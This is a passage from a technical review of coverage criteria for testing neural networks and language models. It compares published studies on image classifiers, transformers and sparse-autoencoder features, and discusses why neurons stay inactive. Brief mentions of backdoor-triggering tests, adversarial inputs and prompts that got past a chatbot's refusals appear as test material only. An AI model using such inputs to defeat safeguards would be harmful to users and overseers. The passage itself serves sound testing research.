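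Adversarial images raised ten coverage scores, but they raised neuron coverage at only one of its four thresholds. Tests that set off the backdoor raised multisection coverage at both settings, top-k coverage at k = 1,000, boundary coverage and strong activation coverage. They did not raise neuron coverage at any threshold. Four scores fell, including neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.5, and five stayed about the same.

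The size of the rises is hard to judge from these results because Usman and colleagues divided each change in coverage by the difference between the highest and lowest values for that criterion, so a tiny rise can look as large as a big one. For boundary coverage, their counts of how many tests hit each item give a better idea. In the ordinary suites, at most about one test hit any region outside a neuron's training range. With 100 adversarial images in the suite, about 69 tests hit the busiest of these regions, and with 100 triggered images, about 65 did. The coverage percentage doesn't reflect this difference because it counts a region as covered whether one test hits it or 65 do.

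Some of the larger counts look wrong, because no neuron in the published results has a count above 255, even in suites of 1,000 tests. The program probably stored these counts in single bytes, which start again from zero after 255.

Usman and colleagues measured only the coverage of the standard test sets for the better-known networks LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 and ResNet20, and for TinyTaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway's centre line. TinyTaxiNet's test set activated 68% of the network's neurons at a threshold of zero, compared with more than 90% for each of the others. Usman and colleagues suggest that this test set may not have exercised the network enough, but they did not compare the difference in coverage with any count of faults.

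They also found that a tenth of LeNet-5's test set reached the same neuron and top-k coverage as the full set. Multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage kept rising as they added tests, so they consider these three better indicators of a test set's quality. But a criterion that counts thousands of small sections can rise with almost any new test, even one unlikely to expose a fault.

### The favourable case

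The main experiments of Yan and colleagues, who call their conclusions "relatively positive", provide the best evidence in favour of coverage. They studied ten pairs of networks and datasets: six image classifiers, two networks that steer a car, a speech recogniser and a text classifier. They counted any wrong answer as a fault. For each network, they built 500 suites of 800 inputs, randomly choosing what share of each suite the network got wrong, between 0% and 70%. They then checked whether suites with more wrong answers had higher coverage.

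Yan and colleagues compared eight criteria, six of which they call structural. Five of these are neuron, top-k, multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage. The sixth, importance-driven coverage, picks out the neurons that contribute most to the network's decisions, groups each neuron's outputs into clusters, and counts how many combinations of clusters the tests hit.

The other two, which they call non-structural, are forms of surprise coverage. A program calculates each test's surprise adequacy, divides the range of possible values into 1,000 sections, and calculates the share that the tests hit. Likelihood-based surprise is high when an input's activations are rare among the training data. Distance-based surprise depends on how far the input's activations are from those of the nearest training input with the same predicted class, compared with how far that training input's activations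 are from other classes.

Yan and colleagues report Spearman correlations, which compare how the suites rank by coverage with how they rank by share of wrong answers. A value of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, −1 means that one is the reverse of the other, and values near 0 mean that they are unrelated. Yan and colleagues treat values up to 0.4 as weak.

They then ran two variations. The first fixed the share of wrong answers at half and varied the number of classes (such as digits or kinds of object) in the suite. The second varied the share of wrong answers again but used only a tenth of the classes, which for handwritten digits means one digit. Both used only the six image classifiers, each with four methods of making adversarial examples, giving 24 correlations per criterion. The table shows how many of the 24 were 0.4 or higher.

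| Criterion | Wrong answers, all classes present | Number of classes | Wrong answers, a tenth of the classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron coverage | 1 | 24 | 23 |
| Top-k neurons | 1 | 24 | 21 |
| Importance-driven | 1 | 19 | 18 |
| k-multisection | 0 | 13 | 16 |
| Boundary | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Strong activation | 8 | 11 | 6 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood-based | 21 | 0 | 19 |
| Surprise coverage, distance-based | 18 | 8 | 20 |

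When every class was present, structural coverage predicted wrong answers poorly. Multisection coverage correlated negatively with them in 23 of the 24 cases. Yan and colleagues explain that inputs the networks got wrong tended to push neurons towards the ends of the ranges seen in training, so many tests hit the same few sections. They tried sign-sign coverage on one network, VGG-16, and found a correlation of −0.54.

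Neuron and top-k coverage correlated much more strongly with the number of classes. Different classes activate different neurons, so a suite with more classes covers more of the network. These correlations look more precise than they are, because Yan and colleagues calculated each one from the typical coverage at ten levels of variety rather than from all the individual suites. But the direction of the result matches what Usman and colleagues found for digits.

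The same mechanism probably explains why structural coverage correlated with wrong answers when the suite contained only a few classes. If a suite consists entirely of threes, a three that the network mistakes for an eight will probably activate some of the neurons that eights normally activate. Coverage rises because no real eight has activated them yet. Once the suite contains all ten digits, real eights have already covered those neurons, so the mistake adds no coverage. As Yan and colleagues added classes to the LeNet-5 suites, the correlation weakened steadily.

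They conclude that the two families of criteria are complementary, because structural coverage can help a tester obtain a varied suite and surprise coverage can help find inputs that the network gets wrong. The conclusion about structural coverage applies less well to multisection coverage than to the other structural criteria, since multisection coverage tracked the number of classes in only about half the cases.

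The benefit of structural coverage seems modest, because a tester with labelled data can count the classes without examining neurons. Coverage would be more useful if it also detected variety within a class, such as pedestrians at night or behind a parked car, but this experiment did not measure whether it does.

The results for surprise coverage are stronger, with correlations of 0.95 or more on both LeNet-5 networks, but they depend on how Yan and colleagues built the suites. They took the inputs that the network classified correctly from the ordinary test data. Most of the inputs it got wrong must have been adversarial, at least for an accurate network. LeNet-5 misclassifies about 128 of its 10,000 ordinary digit images, but a suite of 800 with 70% wrong answers needs 560 misclassified inputs. A criterion that detected only adversarial alterations, not mistakes themselves, would therefore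 also have scored well.

One exception was the least accurate of the ten networks, which was trained to recognise 100 kinds of object. On this network, distance-based surprise coverage fell as the share of wrong answers rose, whichever method produced the adversarial examples. The correlations also dropped steadily when Yan and colleagues lowered the upper limit of the surprise range on one network to exclude the most surprising 2% to 10% of inputs. Testers would want some such limit to keep out irrelevant images, but they have no established way to choose it.

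The two steering networks generally showed stronger correlations, which Yan and colleagues attribute to a finer measure of error. The correlation could still depend on how the images were altered. For one of these networks, neuron coverage correlated with the share of wrong answers at 0.65 when the adversarial images contained added patches and at −0.76 when they had altered lighting.

### What NLC appeared to show

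Yuan and colleagues tested NLC, their measure of how widely a layer's outputs spread, by ranking test suites in advance and checking which coverage criteria put them in the same order. They first ranked the suites by variety. They used a network that judges film reviews and three image classifiers, each in one version for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and another for the larger photographs of ImageNet.

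For each image classifier, they compared the ordinary test set with two suites of noisy copies made from just 100 test images. One suite was as large as the test set, and the other was ten times larger. For the reviews, they shuffled words instead of adding noise. They assumed that the test set was the most varied, followed by the larger suite of copies and then the smaller one. The NLC scores followed this order every time. The scores below are increases over the coverage of the training data.

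| Network and data | Test set | Copies, ten times the size | Copies, same size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 6,006 | 113 | 11 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 404 | 0.004 | 0 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 20,328 | 414 | 50 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 10,694 | 757 | 86 |
| LSTM, film reviews | 1,280 | 133 | 11 |

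Most of the older criteria gave the highest score to the largest suite. Some scored the noisy copies higher than the test set even when the two were the same size. On ResNet50 with CIFAR-10, for example, the test set added 8.9 percentage points of multisection coverage with ten sections per neuron, while the same number of noisy copies added 40.0. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the older criteria respond to quantity rather than diversity.

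But NLC also increases with the size of the test suite. In five of the seven rows, the NLC score was between 8 and 12 times higher when the suite of copies was ten times larger, although the suite still came from only 100 images or reviews. Yuan and colleagues had ranked the larger suite as more varied, so they counted this as a success. The comparison at equal size is better evidence, and the real test set had a much higher NLC score in that comparison.

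They also compared a larger test suite with a more varied one, using BigGAN, a network that generates images of a requested class. The larger suite had 16,000 inputs from half the classes, and the more varied one had 3,200 inputs from all of them. The larger suite scored higher on most older criteria, but the more varied one scored higher on NLC (654 against 281 with the CIFAR-10 version of BigGAN).

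Yuan and colleagues tested whether coverage reflects faults by assuming that a suite of adversarial examples should score higher than the ordinary test set. They made these examples from the CIFAR-10 training images with two methods. Carlini and Wagner's method searches for a very small change that makes the network go wrong, while projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly changes the image slightly in a direction that increases the error. Neuron and top-k coverage were lower for the adversarial suites than for the test set, but NLC, boundary, strong activation and distance-based surprise coverage were higher.

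Yuan and colleagues suspected, however, that boundary, strong activation and distance-based surprise coverage rose because the images were altered, rather than because the network gave wrong answers. To test this, they altered 1,000 test images by the same methods but kept only alterations that left the network's answer unchanged. They argued that this suite should score above zero but below the full test set, since it was a tenth of the size and its alterations caused no mistakes. The table gives the results for ResNet50, with surprise coverage as a number of sections.

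| Criterion | Test set | Adversarial, Carlini–Wagner | Adversarial, PGD | Answer unchanged, Carlini–Wagner | Answer unchanged, PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary | 0% | 3.94% | 13.83% | 3.33% | 0% |
| Strong activation | 0% | 2.73% | 23.22% | 2.30% | 0% |
| Surprise, distance-based | 146 | 336 | 785 | 0 | 463 |
| NLC | 1.0 | 2.4 | 22.9 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

With Carlini and Wagner's method, the harmless alterations raised boundary coverage almost as much as the adversarial ones did. With PGD, the harmless alterations raised distance-based surprise coverage to more than three times the test set's score. So both kinds of coverage can rise sharply on altered images that cause no mistakes. This weakens the favourable results for surprise coverage, because Yan and colleagues' suites included no altered images that the network still classified correctly.

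Only NLC scored the unchanged-answer suites as Yuan and colleagues expected on all three networks. But suite size differed most in this comparison. NLC was roughly 5 to 30 times lower for these suites than for the test set, and among the noisy copies, a tenfold difference in size had often produced a gap about that large. Size alone could therefore explain much of the result. To rule this out, Yuan and colleagues would have needed to use either 10,000 altered images with unchanged answers or only 1,000 ordinary images.

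The adversarial suites also differed in size from the test set. They were made from the 50,000 training images, and the attacks succeeded on over 98% of them, so these suites were almost five times as large. The conclusion is better supported here, because Yuan and colleagues repeated the test with PGD examples made from the 10,000 test images. NLC was 8.6 on ResNet50, still well above the ordinary test set's 1.0.

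### Scores that depend on the order of the tests

Kim and colleagues criticise both NLC and the rankings that Yuan and colleagues used to evaluate it. They argue that a coverage criterion should be monotonic, meaning that coverage never falls when a tester adds a test, because a new test cannot undo what the earlier ones exercised. Neuron coverage is monotonic because a neuron that has been active once stays covered.

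NLC does not have this property, because adding a test can lower the score. This happened with test C in the four-neuron network, and it can also happen with a single neuron, whose NLC is the variance of its activations. If two tests produce activations of 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the variance is (1 + 1) / 2 = 1. A third test with an activation of 1 lowers the variance to (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 2/3.

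This fall comes from the formula alone. Under the rule in the extended version of Yuan and colleagues' 2023 paper, which updates the score only when it rises, the result depends on the order of the tests instead:

| Order of activations | Score after each test | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 2, 1 | 0, then 1; the program rejects the last test | 1 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 0, then 1/4, then 2/3 | 2/3 |

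Batch size should also matter, since the published update formula works on batches. If all three tests are in one batch, the score is 2/3 whatever their order.

Kim and colleagues measured how much the order of tests affects NLC by shuffling the test sets for Yuan and colleagues' image classifiers 20 times and recalculating the score. The lowest score was 0.8% to 4.2% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.5% to 10.4% below it on ImageNet. These differences are too small to overturn the results in the table of noisy copies, where the test set scored at least twice as high as either suite of copies. But they would prevent a tester from ranking two ImageNet suites whose scores were 5% apart, and they could make a suite appear to improve when only the order of its tests had changed.

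Kim and colleagues also found that the last layer contributed over 89% of NLC for every network and dataset, so a tester could learn very little about the other layers from the total score. They suggest reporting each layer separately.

Even within a layer, the sum of covariances loses information. In one of their examples, three neurons each have a variance of 4, and the score is the same whether one pair has a covariance of 2 or two pairs have a covariance of 1. Kim and colleagues propose using the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume over which the outputs spread and would distinguish the two cases. But a single neuron whose output never changes makes the determinant zero, however widely the others vary.

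### Doubts about the assumed rankings

Kim and colleagues also question what the experiments can show, because a suite's ability to reveal faults is not the same as its coverage. A suite made up entirely of adversarial examples may reveal many wrong answers while leaving most ordinary situations untested, just as one test that crashes a program may run very little of its code. A criterion that scored such a suite below the ordinary test set would fail Yuan and colleagues' test, but it might be measuring coverage correctly.

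Kim and colleagues also question whether noisy copies of 100 images are necessarily less varied than a full test set. They compared the average distribution of neuron activations for the two kinds of suite on CIFAR-10, using a measure that is zero when the distributions are identical. With 100 randomly chosen images, the difference was 0.00006. It was about 200 times larger when all 100 came from one cluster of similar images.

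This counterexample is rather weak, because two suites can have the same average distribution even if one contains thousands of different scenes and the other repeats a hundred. For a tester who wants to find new kinds of mistakes, 10,000 different photographs seem more useful than 10,000 noisy versions of 100. But Yuan and colleagues assumed this advantage instead of counting the faults each suite found, so their first set of results shows that NLC tracks a plausible idea of variety but doesn't show that it predicts fault detection.

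To test how well suites find faults, Kim and colleagues used a tool called DeepCrime to produce 101 mutants, which are networks with a deliberately introduced fault that imitates a developer's mistake. A suite "kills" a mutant if its results distinguish the mutant from the original network. The ordinary CIFAR-10 test set killed 44 mutants, while altered images that didn't change the original network's answers killed 46. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that such images would be worse at revealing faults. Kim and colleagues think the alterations push images closer to the boundaries between the network's possible answers, where a small change in the network is more likely to change its answer.

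A difference of two mutants is too small to show that the altered images were better, but it casts doubt on the assumption that they were worse. The experiment also comes closer to the purpose of coverage in ordinary software. A tester with labelled data already knows how many answers in a suite are wrong without measuring coverage, but doesn't know whether the suite would have exposed a fault in the network if there had been one. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing criteria on real faults or mutants, using a series of suites in which each contains all the tests of the one before. Such suites would grow in size along with their coverage, so the experiment would also need suites of equal size to separate the two effects.

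## Does coverage work for language models?

Most of the evidence on coverage comes from networks that classify images. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and much of its computation happens outside ReLU neurons. Before applying any coverage criterion, the tester has to decide which of the values the model computes count as neurons and how to combine them across tokens.

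### Neurons and tokens in a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention module and a feed-forward module. The attention module contains several "heads" that work in parallel. For each token, a head calculates how relevant the other tokens are and averages the numbers that represent them, weighted by relevance. The feed-forward module then processes each token separately, using two ordinary layers with an activation function between them.

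Ren and colleagues, whose study of seven criteria is the broadest test on these models, record outputs at four points in each block:

- the outputs of all the attention heads, joined into one list
- the same list after a further layer has mixed it
- the middle layer of the feed-forward module
- the final output of the feed-forward module

They leave out the queries, keys and values, which are the intermediate numbers the heads use to calculate relevance, because these only serve the attention calculation. But they suggest that future criteria should include these numbers, since the numbers may carry signs of errors.

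Of the four kinds of output, only the middle layer of the feed-forward module comes directly from an activation function. The others are weighted sums or averages, which can be positive or negative and have no natural "off" state. Calling such a neuron inactive means only that its output is below a threshold the tester chose, so it is even less like an unexecuted line of code than an inactive ReLU is.

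Each neuron also produces a separate number for every token. Ren and colleagues average these numbers over the whole input, as testers of image networks pool a filter's outputs over all positions. The average can hide a strong response to a single token. If a neuron outputs 5 for one token and 0 for the other 99, its average is 0.05, so it counts as inactive at a threshold of 0.25. In a text of ten tokens, the same response gives an average of 0.5, so the neuron counts as active. Outputs of 2 and −2 cancel out. Taking the maximum would preserve the strong response, but a long text would then cover many neurons simply because it has more tokens.

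Zhou, Li and colleagues applied several coverage criteria to language models in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024), before Ren and colleagues, who believe their own study is the first of its kind. Zhou and colleagues examined attention and feed-forward modules separately, block by block, and looked at individual tokens as the model generated its answer. They ruled out multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage because these require each neuron's range over the training data. Storing the activations for 8,000 queries, which they put at 0.0002% of the training data, took 5.2 terabytes. A tester using these criteria on a large model has to estimate the ranges from a sample.

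### Error-causing and harmless changes

Ren and colleagues describe six models, but only three appear in their results tables. BERT, with 110 million weights, is an encoder, which reads a whole text at once. Llama-2, with 7 billion, is a decoder, which generates text one token at a time. T5, with 220 million, combines the two designs.

They trained these models further on six tasks. Four were classification tasks: sorting news by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews, recognising questions with the same meaning, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The other two were translation and summarisation.

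The seven criteria were neuron, multisection, boundary, strong activation and causality-aware coverage, plus NLC and NLC+, which updates the score only when it rises. Neuron coverage had three thresholds and multisection coverage had three values of k, making eleven settings in all.

In the favourable results on images, coverage may have risen because the inputs were altered rather than because the network got them wrong. Ren and colleagues' main experiment addresses this problem. For classification, they started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly, balanced across the classes. They made one altered set with three published attacks, which change characters, words or both until the model's answer changes. They made a second set of the same size with similar changes that did not affect the answer. In one example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" in a pair of questions did not change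 the model's answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" made it wrongly treat the two questions as equivalent.

Neuron coverage of BERT had little or no room to rise at thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5, because it was already 1.000 and 0.999 with the original texts alone. In other settings, adding error-causing texts usually raised coverage, but adding harmless texts raised it almost as much. The table shows the rises in percentage points for the settings where coverage had the most room to rise.

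| Criterion | Decoder: harmless | Decoder: error-causing | Encoder: harmless | Encoder: error-causing | Encoder–decoder: harmless | Encoder–decoder: error-causing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| k-multisection, k = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Boundary | 21.6 | 22.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 20.8 | 19.9 |
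| Strong activation | 21.8 | 22.6 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 20.9 |
| Causality-aware | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A tester who saw boundary coverage rise by 22 points could not tell whether the new texts had caused any errors. The clearest exception is neuron coverage of decoder models at the highest threshold, which rose about twice as much with error-causing texts. The larger rise may come from additional edits rather than from the errors themselves, since an attack keeps changing a text until the model's answer changes.

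Ren and colleagues give two figures for how much more coverage error-causing texts achieve than harmless ones on average, 0.32% and 0.28%. The second follows from the totals they state for 33 comparisons, 2.849 for error-causing texts and 2.757 for harmless ones. But the entries in their table add up to only 1.596 and 1.520, which gives an average difference of 0.23%, and none of their tables yields 0.32%.

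These figures are percentage points, because they are differences between two coverage scores. The rise in coverage was about 5% larger with error-causing texts than with harmless ones. The average also includes NLC, which isn't a percentage. Without the two versions of NLC, the average rise was 5.68 points for harmless changes and 5.95 for error-causing ones.

Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison on five subsamples per setting and found a statistically significant difference in 16 of the 26 cases where coverage could still rise. But a difference of about a quarter of a point is too small to help a tester find errors.

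The large rises in boundary coverage may come mostly from the number of texts. Suppose that 5,000 texts set each neuron's range and another 5,000 of the same kind are used as tests. Each neuron's highest output is equally likely to come from either group, so by chance alone the tests should exceed the upper limit for about half the neurons, and likewise for the lower limit. With 10,000 tests, the expected share is two thirds.

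The results for the classification tasks are close to these values. The original 5,000 texts scored 45% to 50% on boundary coverage, and adding 5,000 error-causing texts raised this to 62% to 70%. Ren and colleagues mention samples of 1,000 and 5,000 when they discuss how much data to use for setting ranges and for testing, so a range sample of about 5,000 is plausible.

### Variety, balance and guided generation

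The criteria did better at recognising variety. Ren and colleagues repeated Yuan and colleagues' comparison on texts, again expecting the original suite to score highest, followed by the larger suite of altered copies and then the equal-sized one. They report that 44 of 56 cases followed this order, but their tables contain only 55 cases. One of the 44 also breaks the order, because NLC+ for T5 was 0.479 for the original texts and 0.481 for the larger suite of copies. The correct count is therefore 43 of 55.

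Suites of equal size again give the better comparison. Among these, the original texts scored higher than the copies in 52 of the 55 cases, and the other three were ties in neuron coverage, all at scores above 0.99. Plain NLC followed the full order in only one case out of five, but it ranked the equal-sized suites correctly every time. In four of the five cases it gave the larger suite of copies a lower score than the smaller one, which seems reasonable for repetitive tests.

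To test the effect of category balance, Ren and colleagues compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split equally between two classes. Coverage increased in that order in 30 of 33 cases. For Llama-2, doubling the number of texts from one class raised boundary coverage only from 31.3% to 32.7%, while splitting the 5,000 texts between two classes raised it to 45.0%. Boundary coverage therefore doesn't depend only on the number of texts.

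Coverage can also guide a program that writes new tests. Ren and colleagues changed 1,000 texts by replacing words with synonyms, altering tenses or repeating words. When a changed text raised coverage without changing the model's answer, the program kept it as a starting point for further changes. They counted how many of 10,000 generated texts changed the answer.

| Guidance | Texts that changed the answer, out of 10,000 |
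| --- | --- |
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The share rose from 15.89% to 20.45% when all three criteria guided the program, a gain of 4.56 percentage points, or about 29% more such texts. The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, which doesn't match anything in the table.

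It is less clear that coverage caused the gain. The guided program edits texts it has already changed, so the edits accumulate, while the random method appears to change only the original texts. More edits make a changed answer more likely, and some may alter the meaning enough for a different answer to be correct. Neuron coverage was almost full, so it seldom led the program to keep a text, and it produced almost no gain. A fairer comparison would let the random method keep the same number of changed texts, chosen without regard to coverage.

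On translation and summarisation, the combined guidance reduced BLEU by 10.65%, while random changes reduced it by 7.11%. BLEU measures how closely the output matches a reference text. The combined guidance took more than two hours on these tasks and less than five minutes on classification.

### How far the results carry

By the standards of 2026, these models are old and small. BERT dates from 2018, T5 from 2019 and Llama-2 from 2023. Ren and colleagues found similar patterns across model sizes from 110 million to 7 billion weights. But they cut off inputs after 128 or 256 tokens, and the tasks had short answers or a handful of classes. Current models handle far longer texts and tasks with many steps. Averaging over a long document would hide even more, and the experiments don't show whether coverage reflects variety in a long conversation. Testers outside the company that built a model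 often can't record its activations.

Neuron coverage also seems to saturate on chat models, at least those with about 7 billion weights. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage on three of these models using prompts that ask for harmful content, and neuron coverage was already between 0.99 and 1.00. When harmless, unrelated prompts were added, the scores of five older criteria rose by a relative average of 21.56% on one dataset and 43.26% on another. Neuron coverage rose by only 0.56% on the first dataset. Most of the average increase came from criteria such as top-k patterns, which tend to rise with almost any new input.

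Wei and colleagues propose criteria that ignore most of a model's activity. They record its activations on 100 harmful requests and use principal component analysis to find the 64 directions in each layer along which those activations vary most. Their criteria measure how widely the tests spread along these directions. On the first dataset, the unrelated prompts raised the new scores by an average of only 0.76%.

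That is useful for testing only how a chatbot handles harmful requests, but a tester interested in everything the chatbot does would want the unrelated prompts to count. The new criteria also have some of the weakness that Ren and colleagues found in the old ones. On the same dataset, adding prompts that got past the model's refusals raised the scores by about 7.7%, compared with about 5.8% for the same number of ordinary harmful prompts.

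### Coverage of learned features

A tester who finds an inactive neuron seldom knows what kind of test is missing, because single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things and few have a short description. A sparse autoencoder, a small additional network, provides a different list of items to cover, called features. It rewrites the activations of one layer as a combination of a few features from a long list. The training algorithm learns this list by favouring accurate reproduction of the original activations with only a few features at a time. Another language model can then read the texts that activate a feature and label it, for example as "Historical date and time period formatting".

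Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use such features, which they call concepts, to find out what a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) leaves out. They run each question through the model and average each concept's activation over the tokens. They then compare each concept with the average concept:

```
coverage of a concept = (its activation, added up over all questions) / (mean of this total over all concepts)
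```

A concept's coverage is its total divided by the mean total across concepts, so three concepts with totals of 6, 3 and 0 have coverage of 2, 1 and 0. For a collection of benchmarks, the score is the average over the benchmarks, and a concept counts as missing if its score is practically zero. Adding many questions about football raises the mean and lowers the scores of unrelated concepts. A low score therefore means that a concept is rare compared with others, though the benchmark may still contain plenty of questions about it.

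Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to five open models. Their main results come from testing ten benchmarks of factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning, ethics and bias on Llama 3.1 8B, whose autoencoder has more than 45,000 concepts. Football and the start of new conversations were among the most heavily covered subjects. All but one of the benchmarks missed at least 30% of the concepts. Together, the ten benchmarks missed 314 concepts, including "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements" and several about an assistant explaining its own limits.

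A benchmark that misses 30% of concepts isn't necessarily faulty, because a mathematics benchmark doesn't need to cover football. Bohacek and colleagues used a language model to select the concepts relevant to each benchmark, and it selected between 4.9% and 34.5% of them. Gaps among these relevant concepts are more useful to find. For example, AGI Eval, a reasoning benchmark, lacked a concept labelled "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence". Identifying such a gap depends on an automatic label and on another model's selection of what the benchmark should contain. Labels can also mislead. One concept about adjusting image contrast appeared in a text-only model, where editing scripts and tutorials had activated it.

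Some gaps are easier to check. In SWE-Bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, the method found that compilation and computer security were among the least represented concepts. The tasks come from twelve software projects, none of which is a compiler or a security project. A person could have noticed this from the project list, but the agreement suggests that the method can find real omissions. The coverage scores were also stable, with a standard deviation of 0.025 over 100 repetitions that each left out a random fifth of the questions.

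The list of concepts is less stable. When Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis with the smaller autoencoder of another model, Gemma 2 2B, they found similar themes but no one-to-one match between concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) presents evidence that larger autoencoders may both add concepts that smaller ones lack and split broad concepts into narrower ones. The number of missing concepts therefore depends on the size of the list, much as multisection coverage depends on the number of sections. A smaller autoencoder might have one feature for dates, which any date would cover, while a larger one might have separate features for historical dates and cooking times.

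Averaging over tokens remains a limitation too, because a concept that appears in one sentence of a long question gets a low score. The method can also find only concepts that the autoencoder has learned from the model's activations. If the model doesn't represent some situation internally, the list of concepts won't include it, and the benchmark will appear complete even if the model handles that situation badly.

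A missing concept with a readable label suggests what test to write, which an inactive neuron rarely does. *Less is Enough* (2026) similarly uses missing features to guide the creation of training data. Bohacek and colleagues leave writing new test questions to future work, so their results don't show how many unknown faults such questions would expose.

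## Why was part of the network never activated?

A few checks can usually show why a neuron stayed inactive, even though a tester can't tell directly what the neuron is for. It makes sense to start with the easiest checks, which are to measure coverage again, run the training data through the network, and search for an input that activates the neuron. If the search finds such an input, the tester judges whether it is realistic and then checks whether the neuron affects the output. In the network with four hidden neurons, h3 and h4 count the same in the coverage score, but these checks lead to opposite conclusions about them.

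### Measuring again

Some gaps come only from the measurement settings. Usman and colleagues found that the standard test set activated all of LeNet-1's neurons at a threshold of zero but only 24% at a threshold of 0.75. The other 76% were active but never exceeded 0.75. TinyTaxiNet's low coverage, by contrast, was the same at a threshold of 0.2 as at zero, so the threshold does not explain it.

A tester should therefore measure again at a threshold of zero, without scaling, and pool by the maximum instead of the average, so that a strong response at one position or token still counts. Even then, h3 and h4 would count as never activated, because they output exactly zero in all three tests.

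For activation functions other than ReLU, the tester must also decide what "inactive" means. Many language models use smooth variants such as GELU and SiLU, which output small negative numbers where a ReLU outputs zero. *Revealing the Parallel Multilingual Learning within Large Language Models* (2024) counts a neuron in such a model as active when its output is above zero. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) uses a separate rule for each kind of function. For tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, it counts a neuron stuck near either end as effectively dead. Neuron coverage would count a neuron stuck near 1 as covered, even though that neuron gives nearly the same output for every input.

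### Checking the training data

The training data are a large supply of mostly realistic inputs, and running them through the network takes little compute compared with a search. If some of them activate the neuron, the tests lack something that the training data contain. The tests may be missing a whole class. In one layer of the image classifiers in *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026), between 51% and 79% of neurons were inactive for every example of some classes but active for others.

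The check needs a lot of data. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that rare features often look dead within a single batch of text, so it counts activations over ten to fifty million tokens.

If no training example activates the neuron, training may have left it dead. Training adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the network's error. When a ReLU neuron's weighted sum is negative for every example, a tiny change in its weights leaves its output at zero and the error unchanged, so training doesn't adjust them. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) explains that this makes it difficult for the neuron to recover.

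### How common inactive neurons are, and what causes them

Large language models can contain many inactive neurons. For *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran more than 20 million tokens of varied text and code through the OPT models, which use ReLU. In some layers of the largest model, with 66 billion weights, over 70% of the neurons were never active. The inactive neurons were in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

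Dead neurons also occur in newer models. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) found about 5,630 dead neurons among the 524,288 in Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion weights. In another model, Laguna-XS.2, about 28.5% of the neurons in the first layer were dead. They defined dead neurons differently, as ones that have very low activity and would receive very small updates in training, so a dead neuron's output need not be exactly zero.

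Dewulf and colleagues found that almost all of the dead neurons were the same for web text, mathematics and code. Testing with another subject would therefore probably not activate them. Dewulf and colleagues call these results preliminary, partly because they could examine only the finished models and not their training.

One cause of dead neurons is the position of a layer's inputs relative to zero. Norton (2026) studied programs that learn to play Atari games in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*. The first layers of the programs' networks had fixed random weights and passed 3,136 numbers to a trained layer of 64 ReLU neurons. In Pong, most of the screen is a bright background that never changes, so these numbers vary little compared with their distance from zero.

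Each neuron has a boundary that separates the inputs that activate it from those that don't. If all the input screens lie close together and far from zero, a random boundary usually doesn't pass between them, so the neuron is active for every screen or for none. When Norton subtracted the average screen from each screen, the number of live neurons rose from 3–6 to 59–63.

A large training step can also kill a neuron by pushing its weighted sum below zero for every input. This happens more easily when the neuron has many inputs. If a step changes each of 3,136 weights by 0.001, and the inputs are about 1 in size, the sum can move by about 3. Norton considers the evidence for this cause weaker. The study covers only three games and small networks, and most comparisons rest on single runs.

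Dewulf and colleagues attribute the dead neurons in their models to Muon, a training algorithm popular for language models. Muon can keep giving small updates to neurons that already receive a weak training signal, until they contribute almost nothing. Changing the training data partway through can also make neurons dormant (almost inactive). In *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), about half of the neurons in a standard network became dormant when it learned new classes of images in stages, but most other training methods kept the share near zero.

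Inactive neurons are therefore a common by-product of training, and a network that has them can still do its task well. Some of Norton's networks learned to play Pong at an expert level with only three to eight active neurons, though they took much longer to train.

A neuron that stays at zero on all the available data may still respond to some rare input, as Voita and colleagues point out about their own results. In the four-neuron network, a single training example with x1 + x2 above 1.5 would show that h3 can be active. If the network came from a supplier who did not share the training data, the tester has to search for such an input.

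### Searching by gradient ascent

Gradient ascent starts from a known input and adjusts it in small steps. At each step, a program calculates how the neuron's weighted sum would change if each input value rose slightly, then changes the values to increase the sum. It must use the sum because the neuron's output stays at zero until the sum becomes positive, and until then small changes to the input don't affect the output.

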